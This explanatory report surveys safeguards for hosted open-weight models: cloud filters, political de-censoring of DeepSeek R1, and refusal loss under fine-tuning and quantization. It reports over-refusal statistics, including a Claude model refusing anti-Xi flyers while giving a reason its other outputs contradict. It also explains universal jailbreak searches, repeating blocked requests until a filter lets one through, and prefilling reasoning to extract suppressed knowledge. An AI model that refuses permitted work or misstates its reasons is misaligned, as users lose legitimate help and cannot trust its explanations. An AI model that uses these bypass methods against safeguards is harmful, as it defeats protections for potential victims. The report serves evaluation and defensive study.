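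On Bedrock, a customer has to create a guardrail and name it in each request. Since April 2026, an organization's administrators have also been able to force a guardrail onto every request from all of its accounts, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*. Individual teams can't edit this guardrail, but administrators can exempt particular models or choose a selective mode that checks only the parts of a prompt that the calling software has tagged. This mode relies on each team to tag the right text.

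The two clouds also handle overlapping guardrails differently. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) specifies that Bedrock enforces all guardrails that apply, so a team can make the company's rules stricter but not looser. On Azure, a guardrail that a customer attaches to an agent (a model that can use tools) completely replaces the one on the underlying model. If the model's guardrail checks for violence and the agent's doesn't, nothing checks for violence. A company that moves from one cloud to the other with the same settings could end up with different protection.

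Bedrock's own abuse detection also covers open-weight models less thoroughly. AWS keeps all traffic for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and flagged traffic for OpenAI's closed models for 30 days, but exempts gpt-oss from this retention. AWS doesn't explain the difference. Presumably OpenAI and Anthropic want this monitoring for models that only they and their partners can offer, and see less point in it for weights that anyone can run elsewhere.

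Google offers open-weight models as a managed service in its Model Garden catalog. In September 2025, Google Cloud noted that its managed Llama 4 endpoint, unlike those for earlier versions, did not use Llama Guard, a filter model made by Llama's developer, Meta. Customers who wanted Llama Guard had to run it themselves and send it every prompt and answer. Google Cloud said that its own filter, Model Armor, could at that time be placed directly in the path of requests to managed models only for the closed Gemini models, and only when they weren't streaming. For other managed models, the customer's software had to call Model Armor separately. Customers who ran a model themselves on Google Kubernetes Engine could also put Model Armor in the request path if the model used OpenAI's request format. Under these arrangements, which Google may have changed since, a customer who switched from managed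 Gemini to managed Llama lost the option of a built-in filter.

A router's filter has an advantage over a host's because it applies no matter which host receives the request. If OpenRouter switches hosts mid-conversation, the customer's text-matching rules still apply. But these rules only match wording, so a rule against "nerve agent" blocks a history essay that uses the term and lets through a request that describes the same substance by its chemical structure.

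None of these filters covers everything people mean by safety. Azure's four harm categories include weapons, under violence, but not hacking, the area where testers have found open-weight models most willing to help. Filters can't fully correct political slant either. A deployer could use Bedrock's banned topics to stop a model from discussing Taiwan, but no filter can supply an answer that the model was trained to avoid.

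### Requests that never reach the model

Timm and colleagues provide some of the clearest numbers on how often input filters block requests. In July 2026 they sent 360 dangerous requests, without any jailbreak, to four closed models through the developers' own APIs. Half were technical questions that didn't state a harmful purpose, and half made the harm obvious. The table shows the share each API rejected before the model began to answer, with the technical questions first.

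| Subject | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 80.6% / 83.3% | 97.2% / 100% | 80.6% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Chemical | 38.9% / 38.9% | 2.8% / 0% | 2.8% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2.8% / 8.3% | 0% / 0% | 19.9% / 2.8% | 100% / 100% |
| Explosives | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 5.6% / 11.1% | 100% / 100% |
| Hacking | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 80.6% / 94.4% | 100% / 100% |

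A model can still refuse requests that its API's filter lets through, so a low block rate doesn't mean that the model complied. GPT-5.6 Sol's API let nearly all the chemical requests through, and the model then refused every one, over ten attempts at each. The test included no harmless requests, so a filter that blocked everything would score 100%, and a high block rate doesn't prove that a filter is good.

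The study's jailbreak results give a rough idea of how much the filters contribute. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques, looking for "universal" ones that worked on at least 75% of the requests in a subject. They found 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 63 for Grok 4.5, but none in biology, the subject in which both APIs blocked most requests. This suggests that the input filters provided much of the protection in biology. But blocking doesn't explain all the results. Grok's API rejected 39% of the chemical requests, yet chemistry was still its cheapest subject to break, at an estimated $102 per universal jailbreak. GPT-5.6 Sol's API blocked few requests about chemicals or explosives, yet the researchers found no universal jailbreak for it in any subject.

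These numbers come from closed models with their developers' filters, so they show how much protection a well-funded developer can add. A host of an open-weight model starts without those filters. According to Timm and colleagues, the strongest safeguards they tested appear to have taken more than a year of repeated testing and improvement.

They also note that a repeated request may be blocked on one attempt and get through on another, but they don't explain why. With an output filter, differences in the wording of the model's answers can cause this, but here the model hasn't answered yet. The filter may time out and let the request through, as can happen on Azure. The request's score may also be so close to the threshold that small numerical differences between servers change the result. Or the company may be running two versions of the filter during an update.

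The variation may be rarer than it sounds. Each subject had 36 requests of each type, and 15 of the 16 figures in the table strictly between 0% and 100% correspond to a whole number of requests out of 36. This would be expected if the filters either always or never blocked almost every given request. Ablove and colleagues found that Chinese chat services block inputs with the same consistency.

When a filter's blocking varies between attempts, repeating a request makes it more likely to get through. If the filter blocks the request with probability $q$ on each independent attempt, the chance that it gets through at least once in $n$ attempts is $1 - q^n$. A filter that blocks a request 90% of the time has about a 65% chance of letting it through at least once in ten attempts. A router that treats a host's "blocked" error as an ordinary failure may automatically send the same request to another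 host that has no such filter.

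## How do hosts retrain models to remove political censorship, and does it work?

De-censoring is post-training meant to make a model answer political questions that its developer trained it to avoid or answer with a slant. Two American companies did this to DeepSeek R1 in the first half of 2025 and published the new weights. The search company Perplexity released R1 1776 on February 18, according to Artificial Analysis' *R1 1776*, and Microsoft followed with MAI-DS-R1. Both companies also hosted their modified versions.

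The basic technique is supervised fine-tuning. The modifier collects questions that the model censors, pairs each one with the answer it should have given, and adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. For a question $x$ and a replacement answer made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, training reduces the quantity

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

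where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the question and the tokens so far. Nothing in the formula refers to truth or balance. The model learns whatever the replacement answers contain, and the effect reaches other questions and other languages only if the model generalizes.

### Perplexity's R1 1776

According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, Perplexity worked out what R1 censors by starting with about 300 topics that human experts had identified as censored in China. It built a multilingual classifier to detect text about these topics and used it to find 40,000 prompts. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* describes these as users' prompts that had already triggered censored answers. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* says only that the classifier marked them as sensitive, in which case R1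 may have answered some of them normally. The figures of 300 and 40,000 come from these press accounts, and Perplexity's model card gives neither.

Perplexity then had to find good answers, which it called one of its biggest challenges. R1 writes out its reasoning, so each new answer needed correct facts and a plausible chain of reasoning. The Decoder notes that Perplexity hasn't disclosed exactly where the answers and reasoning came from. The company then fine-tuned R1 on the prompts and answers and released the result under the MIT license, which lets any other host serve it.

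Perplexity tested its retrained R1 on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitized answer. Including sanitized answers made sense because R1 censors mostly through stock answers. Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes the retrained model as "unbiased, accurate, and factual" and reports that it matched the original R1 on math and reasoning.

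Perplexity reported these results about its own model, and the test is narrower than that description suggests. It measured evasion, so it can't show that the answers are accurate or unbiased. It also covered subjects that Perplexity already knew were sensitive, which probably overlapped heavily with its training topics. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the model will answer questions about censored subjects the experts missed.

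### Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft wanted to remove R1's political restrictions and strengthen its refusals of harmful requests. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* lists about 350,000 multilingual examples, developed internally, on topics with reported biases. It also lists 110,000 safety examples from Tulu 3, a published training set that teaches models to decline certain requests. Microsoft presumably included the safety examples partly as a precaution, because a model that learns to stop refusing one kind of question may become more willing to answer others.

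Microsoft generated the reasoning and answers for both sets with R1 itself, but it doesn't explain how a censored model came to write uncensored answers. Microsoft may have steered R1 while it was writing. R1 has plenty of knowledge about the subjects it avoids, and *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how to reach it. If someone else writes the first words of the model's reasoning, such as "I know that", the model may continue with a detailed description of the 1989 protests. Microsoft could also have given R1 source documents to work from.

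Microsoft compared its model with R1 and R1 1776 on 3,300 prompts about blocked topics, in 11 languages, and on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench. All the figures below come from Microsoft.

| Measure | R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked-topic prompts answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| How well answers addressed the question (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| Harmful requests that succeeded, judged by the answer | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
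| Harmful requests that succeeded, judged by the reasoning | 39.4% | 32.5% | 13.4% |
| Math problems in Chinese solved | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |

The two retrained models answered almost everything. (Microsoft wrote in its summary that its model "blocked" 99.3% of the samples, obviously meaning "unblocked".) MAI-DS-R1's answers were more relevant, but Microsoft probably used similar material for its training set and its test, which would favor its model. Like Perplexity, Microsoft didn't score accuracy or slant.

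Of the 320 harmful requests, R1 1776 fulfilled 154 and the original R1 fulfilled 141. A gap that small could easily be chance, so these results are not good evidence that Perplexity's retraining made R1 more dangerous. MAI-DS-R1 fulfilled 67, an improvement far too large to be chance. But more than half of that improvement came from requests for copyrighted text, which have little to do with danger. Going by the published rates, there were 80 of these requests, of which R1 fulfilled 60 and MAI-DS-R1 fulfilled 21. Of the other 240, R1 fulfilled 34%, R1 1776 fulfilled 38% and MAI-DS-R1 fulfilled 19%. MAI-DS-R1's safety training worked well on chemical and biological requests, where the rate fell from 36% to 14%, and less well on hacking requests, where it fell from 52% to 38%.

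Microsoft's results also only partly support Perplexity's claim that removing the censorship left the model's reasoning intact. R1 1776 did as well as R1 on competition math and on math problems in English, but it lost about eight points on math problems in Chinese. Microsoft had an interest in finding such a fault, but the drop suggests that Perplexity's training affected the model's Chinese in a way that Perplexity's reasoning tests didn't detect.

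### The same questions in Chinese

The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, tried R1 1776 in Perplexity's free service soon after the release. Its *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the model handled most contentious topics with more nuance in English, but that its answers in Chinese were largely unchanged. When asked about Taiwan in Chinese, the model still called the island an inalienable part of China "since ancient times".

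Hugging Face user iliang posted a similar example in *The model's output remains censored by CCP when using Chinese for dialogue*. When the model was asked in Chinese whether Taiwan is a country, its reasoning included plans to stay neutral, but also to avoid words such as "country" and "president" and to keep the answer consistent with the Chinese government's position. The final answer repeated that position almost word for word.

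These reports seem to conflict with Microsoft's figure of 99.1%. R1 1776 failed on only about 30 of Microsoft's 3,300 prompts. If the 11 languages had equal shares, about 300 of the prompts were in Chinese, so the model would have answered 90% of those even if every failure had been in Chinese. Most likely, the tests measured different things. Microsoft's measure would probably count the Taiwan answer as a success because it is long, relevant and not a refusal. The China Media Project was looking for official framing, and found it. However, its test was informal and gives no rate to compare with Microsoft's.

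SpeechMap, an open project that tracks what models refuse to write, has better data on how strongly language affects DeepSeek's own models. It put 50 China-related questions to them in English, Chinese and Finnish, and a language model sorted the responses into complete answers, evasions and refusals. According to China Media Project's analysis of the data, *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), V3 gave complete answers to 52% of the questions in Chinese, R1 to 30%, and the updated R1-0528 to 2%, or one question. In English, R1-0528 was slightly more open than the first R1.

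A de-censored model can quickly go out of date. Perplexity made R1 1776 from the January 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek released a stronger R1 four months later, and Perplexity's changes did not carry over to it. A host that wanted both the better reasoning and freer answers had to retrain the new model, which was much more tightly controlled in Chinese.

### A crawler for forbidden topics

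The makers' tests all cover only topics that someone thought of in advance. Rager and colleagues tried to avoid this limitation with a program that searches for refused topics automatically, much as a web crawler finds pages by following links.

The crawler begins by prompting the model about the phrase "a sensitive topic". It also writes the opening of the model's response, for example a sentence saying that the model remembers the full list of forbidden topics, followed by the start of a numbered list. The model tends to continue the list. The crawler keeps the first ten items, translates any Chinese into English and drops duplicates.

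The crawler then checks each new item without the forced opening, because that opening could make a model invent forbidden topics. The model writes six requests about the item and tries to answer them. If it refuses at least half the time, the crawler records the item as refused and starts another round from it. At the end, a language model groups the refused items into topics.

The researchers first ran the crawler on Tulu-3-8B, whose developers published the 36 topics they trained it to refuse. The crawler found 30 of them according to the paper's breakdown, or 31 according to the abstract. On this model, it had only a small advantage over directly asking the model what it refuses, which found 28 topics with fewer prompts. On DeepSeek's model, however, the crawler found the politically sensitive topics that the direct question missed.

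It was not the full R1 that they crawled, but DeepSeek-R1-70B, one of the distilled Llama models, and the 70B version of R1 1776. The politically sensitive part of their results table looks roughly like this:

| Model | Topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Answered |
| Claude-Haiku-3.5 | Answered |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | Refused in every category, including Taiwan, human rights and protests |
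| R1-1776-70B, 8-bit | Refused in ten categories, but answered on protests and "subversive content" |
| R1-1776-70B, 16-bit | Answered in all ten of those categories |

The two versions of R1-1776-70B came from the same training and differed only in that one was quantized to 8 bits. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit version described the protests and the crackdown, while the 8-bit version skipped its reasoning and refused. Perplexity's fine-tuning may have changed the weights so slightly that rounding them to 8 bits partly undid it, although the comparison doesn't prove that this was the cause.

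Rager and colleagues saw similar refusals through Perplexity's own API. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated an unquantized version during development but was serving a quantized one, which censored substantially more. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025, seven weeks after the release. Customers who had read the published test results could therefore have been using a version Perplexity had never tested.

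The China Media Project published its test on March 4, before the fix. If Perplexity's free service used the same quantized copy as the API, quantization rather than a failure of the retraining may have caused some of the official framing in the Chinese answers. Someone would have to repeat the questions on the full-precision weights to find out.

The crawler's results also have limits. The controlled comparison covers only the 70B model, so it doesn't show how quantization affects the full model. A category counts as refused if the crawler found refused topics in it, so the table doesn't show how often a model refuses ordinary questions. A model that rarely refuses can still be marked as refusing in every category. This probably explains most of the apparent conflict with Naseh and colleagues, who found that the distilled models censored almost nothing. The crawler also can't distinguish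 deliberate training from an accident of the training data, and it detects refusals but not slanted answers, which Rager and colleagues leave to future work.

### Whose answers replaced DeepSeek's?

Some critics argue that Perplexity replaced one country's slant with another's. A personal blog, *DeepSeek and R1-1776, Censorship as the New Currency* (2025), argues that the company "merely rebranded" the bias, and points to the name R1 1776, which refers to the year of the American Declaration of Independence. A complaint on the model's Hugging Face page, FICON-Team's *R1-1776 is a model that exhibits more bias against China*, says the model is more biased against China than ChatGPT is.

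Neither critic offers measurements, but Perplexity hasn't published the training pairs, or the sources behind them, that would answer the criticism. Microsoft didn't entirely avoid the problem by having R1 write its new answers. Their content would come mainly from what R1 had already learned, but Microsoft still chose the questions and presumably decided which answers were good enough to keep.

How much this matters depends on the question. For the killings of 1989, a modifier mostly has to restore facts that DeepSeek trained the model to leave out, and critics of R1 1776 would have to show that its facts are wrong. Taiwan's status is harder because the wording itself is disputed. In iliang's example, the model stated Beijing's claim as historical fact. One user replied that nothing in the answer was obviously incorrect, and quoted joint statements in which the United States acknowledges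 Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. Those statements don't justify the model's wording, because in diplomatic language "acknowledges" stops short of agreement. An answer could instead attribute the claim to Beijing, explain that Taiwan has its own elected government, and add that most countries don't formally recognize it as a state. People on both sides might still object to the emphasis, but readers would at least learn that there is a dispute.

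Removing refusals doesn't remove all slant. China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025) tested small DeepSeek models that other people had modified and labeled "uncensored". It asked about the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, in which thousands of schoolchildren died. China allows discussion of the disaster, but only along lines the Communist Party has set. The study found techniques of official opinion guidance in the "uncensored" models, in a version on Hugging Face's servers, and in DeepSeek's own app.

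*Guided Intelligence*, a later report by Colville, Yang and colleagues from the same group, tested models from ten companies, including models that other developers had built on Chinese weights. None was completely free of the Chinese government's framing. A model from Abeja, a Japanese company that builds on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, eventually answered in Chinese when asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang. One response described the model as developed by Alibaba Cloud and "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". The researchers asked each question only three times and judged the answers qualitatively, and the report was funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign influence campaigns. The Abeja example is still striking because the slant survived the company's training of the model for Japanese users.

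China's approval process helps explain why slant is so common. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, describes a 2,000-question test that a model must pass before public release. The model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of the questions, either by refusing or by answering within approved boundaries, and it may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. A developer can't meet both requirements just by making the model refuse everything political, so it has good reason to train the model to give approved answers. Anyone retraining the model who looks only for refusals will miss those answers.

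Some of the slant may come from pretraining rather than post-training. Waight and Yang (2026) and their co-authors, writing in *Nature*, found that state-coordinated Chinese media influence models through their training data, even when China doesn't regulate the developer. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that two American models, Claude Opus and GPT-4o, were friendlier to Beijing when they answered in Chinese than when they answered in English. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) found differences between ChatGPT's answers in simplified characters, which mainland China uses, and its answers in the traditional characters common in Taiwan. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) found that both the language of a question and the country where a model was developed affect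 its stance on American and Chinese issues.

If American models without any DeepSeek training lean toward Beijing's positions when they answer in Chinese, fine-tuning R1 on a list of censored topics is unlikely to make its Chinese answers match its English ones. Whoever retrains the model would need to set a standard for what the Chinese answers should contain and test the model against it in Chinese.

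### American models also refuse political criticism

The Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on content disputes at Meta, tested ten models from American companies and DeepSeek in March 2026. Its report, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), compared five places that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). For each place, the researchers asked the models about a named leader, that leader's office, a governing institution and the government as a whole.

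Two of the seven questions asked for critical material, one for a protest flyer and the other for a satirical limerick. The researchers sent the questions in English from Australia and repeated each five times. They used Google's and Microsoft's clouds with the optional filters off, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves.

On average the models refused 14% of the requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The Board reports these rates for individual models:

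| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

DeepSeek's models had about the same gap as models from Google and Meta, and a smaller one than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Claude model declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping but produced all five against Donald Trump. Its refusal to produce one against Turkey's president included the claim that it follows a rule that applies to every political figure, "regardless of country". The Trump flyers contradict that claim, and the Board warns that a model's stated reasons do not reliably explain why it refused.

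(The Board's separate table of refusals about Taiwan appears to have some labels mixed up. Its figures for the two Gemini models match the overall rates that the Board reports for the two DeepSeek models, and vice versa. The rates above come from the Board's text, which fits its quoted examples.)

The Board can't determine the cause, and the test used fairly few prompts and countries. Models may have learned from news coverage that criticizing the Thai king is dangerous, or developers may have trained them to be careful about protests in places where protesters go to prison. Models refused an average of 41% of opinion questions for both groups of countries, so the gap is specific to certain kinds of request. Other tests also find that models developed outside China often refuse. *Model Audit*, a 2026 comparison of how models answer in Chinese and English, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused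 23.8% of its prompts and DeepSeek V4 Pro 22.5%. SpeechMap placed OpenAI 16th and Anthropic 18th of 19 developers on its general ranking for controversial speech.

Anyone who retrains DeepSeek using an American model as the standard for "uncensored" could therefore carry over that model's refusals. The refusal rates also understate how much DeepSeek's models differ from the others. DeepSeek's models almost never declined to give an opinion on a government, but their answers can still repeat the official line.

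### Newer models

R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1 both started from a model that DeepSeek has since replaced several times, but the need for such retrained versions remains. In April 2026, CEIAS used OpenRouter to put 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories to Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5, then had Claude score how far each answer drifted into Chinese official positions. Excluding Taiwan, 24% of English answers and 59% of Mandarin answers on the ten most sensitive topics drifted significantly. GLM-5's share rose from 8% in English to 62% in Mandarin, while Qwen 3.5's was about 14% in both.

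Many of these questions had nothing to do with China. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 soon began discussing the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. Perplexity's method, which started from topics censored in China, might miss a question like that. CEIAS asked each question only once in each language, and OpenRouter may have sent the questions to hosts with different settings. The results therefore show what a typical customer would get, not what the reference weights would produce.

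Hosts can also get past this kind of censorship without retraining. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* tested two easier techniques on R1-0528, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5, all of which began with honesty scores below 30%. In one, the model continues plain text instead of answering in its usual chat format. In the other, the prompt includes a few sample questions and answers before the real question. Both made the models much more truthful. A host could add sample questions and answers to its system prompt in an afternoon, although deployers' own instructions might interfere with them.

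Web search may also reduce censorship. Colville and colleagues found that Kimi K2 Thinking followed official narratives closely when it ran on Hugging Face without internet access. On Moonshot's own international site, where it could search, it gave balanced answers to some of the same questions and cited groups such as Human Rights Watch. A filter on the site cut off other answers partway. A different host could offer search without the filter, but the balance of the answers would depend on which sources the search returned.

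Some refusals come from instructions rather than weights, and those are even easier to change. After SpeechMap reported a drop in the score of xAI's Grok 4 Fast, xAI edited the system prompt it adds to requests. The reasoning version's score rose from 77.5% to 94.1% without new training.

A de-censored model is useful to most customers only while someone hosts it. Perplexity's Hugging Face page for R1 1776 has shown 57,030 downloads in a month, a chat window for trying the model through a host, and 12 quantized versions. Given what Rager and colleagues found, anyone who serves one of those versions should test it for censorship first. Microsoft's Hugging Face page for *MAI-DS-R1* showed only 284 monthly downloads in October 2025, and none of the outside hosts connected to the site offered the model. Microsoft's own catalog still listed it in March 2026.

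## How are safeguards weakened or removed on hosted models?

De-censoring deliberately removes political refusals. Protection against harmful requests can also weaken, often unintentionally. A host may serve the weights without replacing the developer's filters, or offer a version whose refusals someone has deliberately removed. A company can also weaken refusals by accident when it trains the model for a product or quantizes it to save money.

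### Filters that nobody replaces

A developer's filters run on the developer's servers, so a host that downloads the weights and adds none of its own runs the model without filters. In PointGuard AI's test of DeepSeek R1 on Azure, jailbreaks succeeded far more often without Microsoft's filters, which gives a rough idea of how much this can matter.

Hosts have commercial reasons to leave filters off, because filters take computing time, delay answers and turn away some legitimate customers. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) mentions that OpenAI's safety filters refused five of GPT-5.4's tasks and three of GPT-5.3-Codex's on one coding benchmark. Cursor scored each refusal as a failure, so the filters lowered both models' results. Customers who choose models by such scores will tend to favor the services that block the fewest requests.

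### Models sold as uncensored

Some hosts offer models whose refusals someone has removed by further training or by editing the weights. This costs very little compared with training a model from scratch. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a congressional report says the refusal rate of the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) was cut from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. If the modified weights are then published, others can use them without paying for the modification.

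The host Featherless offers one such model, Venice Uncensored. The chat service Venice made it with the developer Eric Hartford and the Dolphin AI team from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. In *AskVenice/venice-uncensored* (2025), Featherless describes the model as having no "built-in moralizing refusals" and letting users set its behavior through the system prompt, and emphasizes users' personal responsibility for the output. Featherless also lists as a feature that the model doesn't log or judge what users ask, but weights can't log anything, and whether anyone keeps the prompts depends on the host.

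An "uncensored" service can still have limits. Dataconomy reports that Venice's own service has a "Safe Venice" mode, which paying users can turn off, and that Venice otherwise adds no restrictions to those already in its models. But a user's post on Venice's feedback board, *"Removing the system prompt" does not completely remove venice.ai's system prompt*, says that Venice's instructions still forbid sexual content involving minors and tell the models to deny requests that involve violence. The user wanted Venice to drop nearly all of these instructions, but accepted that the restriction on minors might stay. The user's description of the instructions may be inaccurate if it came from asking a model.

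A limit in Venice's system prompt applies only on Venice's service. It doesn't come with the weights that Featherless serves, so Featherless has to set its own. OpenRouter still screens for child sexual abuse material when a customer uses it to reach an uncensored model.

Venice defends its approach mainly on grounds of privacy and freedom, objecting that the major AI companies store users' content and restrict what users are "permitted to know". There are also practical reasons for the approach, since adults write violent and sexual fiction and security researchers need help with malicious code, as Hugging Face did after its break-in.

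These reasons are most convincing when the user bears the consequences. When someone asks for help harassing a former partner, the former partner gets hurt, and "personal responsibility" protects the victim only if somebody can later identify the user. Identifying the user is harder if the service keeps no prompts. Such a service also can't monitor an account over time, although it can still filter each request as it arrives.

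Defenders can reply that anyone can download uncensored weights and run them at home. That argument is fairly good in the case of Venice Uncensored, which takes up about 24 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight and fits on a powerful home computer. It is much weaker for the largest models, because a trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. Most people can't use an uncensored model of that size unless a host offers one.

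### When training for a product weakens refusals

A company that fine-tunes a model to solve math problems or sort customer reviews can change which requests the model refuses without meaning to. Researchers have known this since 2023. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples severely damaged a model's safety. Screening the training data for harmful content won't prevent this, because the data contains none.

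The same effect appeared in later tests with several kinds of ordinary data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attacks on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B succeeded more often after fine-tuning on school math problems, sentiment labels or code. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training on the same math problems substantially weakened safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than training on harmful data did. That study used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged.

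Fine-tuning doesn't always weaken a model's safeguards. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 100 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. The model's harm score on the 520 AdvBench requests was 1.01 before training and 1.00 afterwards. Lower is safer, and such scales usually start at 1, so both scores are about as low as the test can give. However, AdvBench requests are blunt, and a test with jailbreaks might have found some damage.

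The two results for Llama-3.1-8B may differ partly because 100 examples is very little training. The type of example also seems to matter, since other experiments in *Safety Offset Learning* suggest that harmless training weakens safeguards more when it teaches a model to answer questions it would otherwise have tended to refuse. A company that trains on security reports or medical records may therefore be at greater risk than one that trains on recipes.

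Chance also affects how much fine-tuning weakens safeguards. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared five models trained in similar ways on Alpaca and found that their harmfulness varied from run to run. A modifier who tests one version and then retrains it would have to test again. The study also checked the models' answers for toxic language, which a test that only counts refusals would miss. After fine-tuning on Dolly, another general instruction set, OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o-mini threatened to kill a user for voting, which the original model never did.

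Modifiers can reduce these side effects. RefusalGuard, a training method meant to protect refusals, preserved safety much better than standard LoRA in its developers' tests while keeping competitive math scores. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes using information from the original weights to repair models that have already lost refusals. With either method, the modifier first has to compare the new model's safety with the original's.

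### Composer 2, a retrained Kimi under a new name

Cursor's March 2026 announcement of its coding model Composer 2 didn't mention that Cursor had built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat reports that a developer known as Fynn found out within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a program on his own computer. The requests contained a model identifier that began with "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model, and quickly blocked it for Composer 2 as well.

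A Cursor vice president confirmed the origin within hours, and co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a March 20 post quoted by Willison (2026) and said that Cursor was using Kimi through the host Fireworks AI under an authorized commercial partnership. All three companies contributed to the product, but customers saw only Cursor's name at launch.

Cursor's technical report, published later that month, names Kimi K2.5 and describes extensive retraining. Cursor first continued the model's main training on mostly code, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts coding tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. Cursor rewarded qualities such as correctness, coding style and communication. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, Cursor said only about a quarter of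 the computing power behind the final model went into the original Kimi.

The report compares the two models on three coding benchmarks:

| Benchmark, run in Cursor's own test software | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 |

It contains no comparison of refusals or any other test of safety. Cursor also didn't test safety when choosing Kimi over two other Chinese models. It chose Kimi mainly for the model's knowledge of code, its ability to keep track of edits and how efficiently Cursor could run it.

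It is unclear whether Composer 2 refuses requests for malware as often as Kimi K2.5 does. The fine-tuning studies give some reason to expect weaker refusals, but they covered much smaller models and far lighter training. Cursor already had both models running in the same test software, so a basic comparison of refusals would have taken little extra work.

The House inquiry into Cursor's maker, Anysphere, later criticized the late disclosure. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee warn in a joint report that companies can adapt and rename a model and pass it into other products, "each carrying the original model's training and behavior". But the behavior may not carry over unchanged after retraining as heavy as Cursor's.

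Knowing a model's origin still helps customers decide what to look for. Bot Mutiny writes that the House report cites research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A company buying a coding tool might want to test for that, but only if it knows the underlying model is Chinese. Cursor has since become more open, and named Kimi K2.5 as the base model when it announced Composer 2.5 in May 2026.

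The developer may not know where its model ends up either, because downloading the weights requires no payment or commercial agreement. Airbnb uses customized Qwen models in customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report says that Airbnb had not paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one.

### What quantization does to refusals

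Early results on how quantization affects safety pointed in different directions. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or even improved a model's trustworthiness. An audit of 66 quantized models, *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025), found no method that was consistently the safest, according to a later review by Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*

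*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports some of the largest safety losses. It tests whether checking only the quality of a quantized model's answers would reveal a loss of safety. The study covers 51 combinations of model and precision, from six models with at most about 7 billion parameters. In nine of these combinations, quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points.

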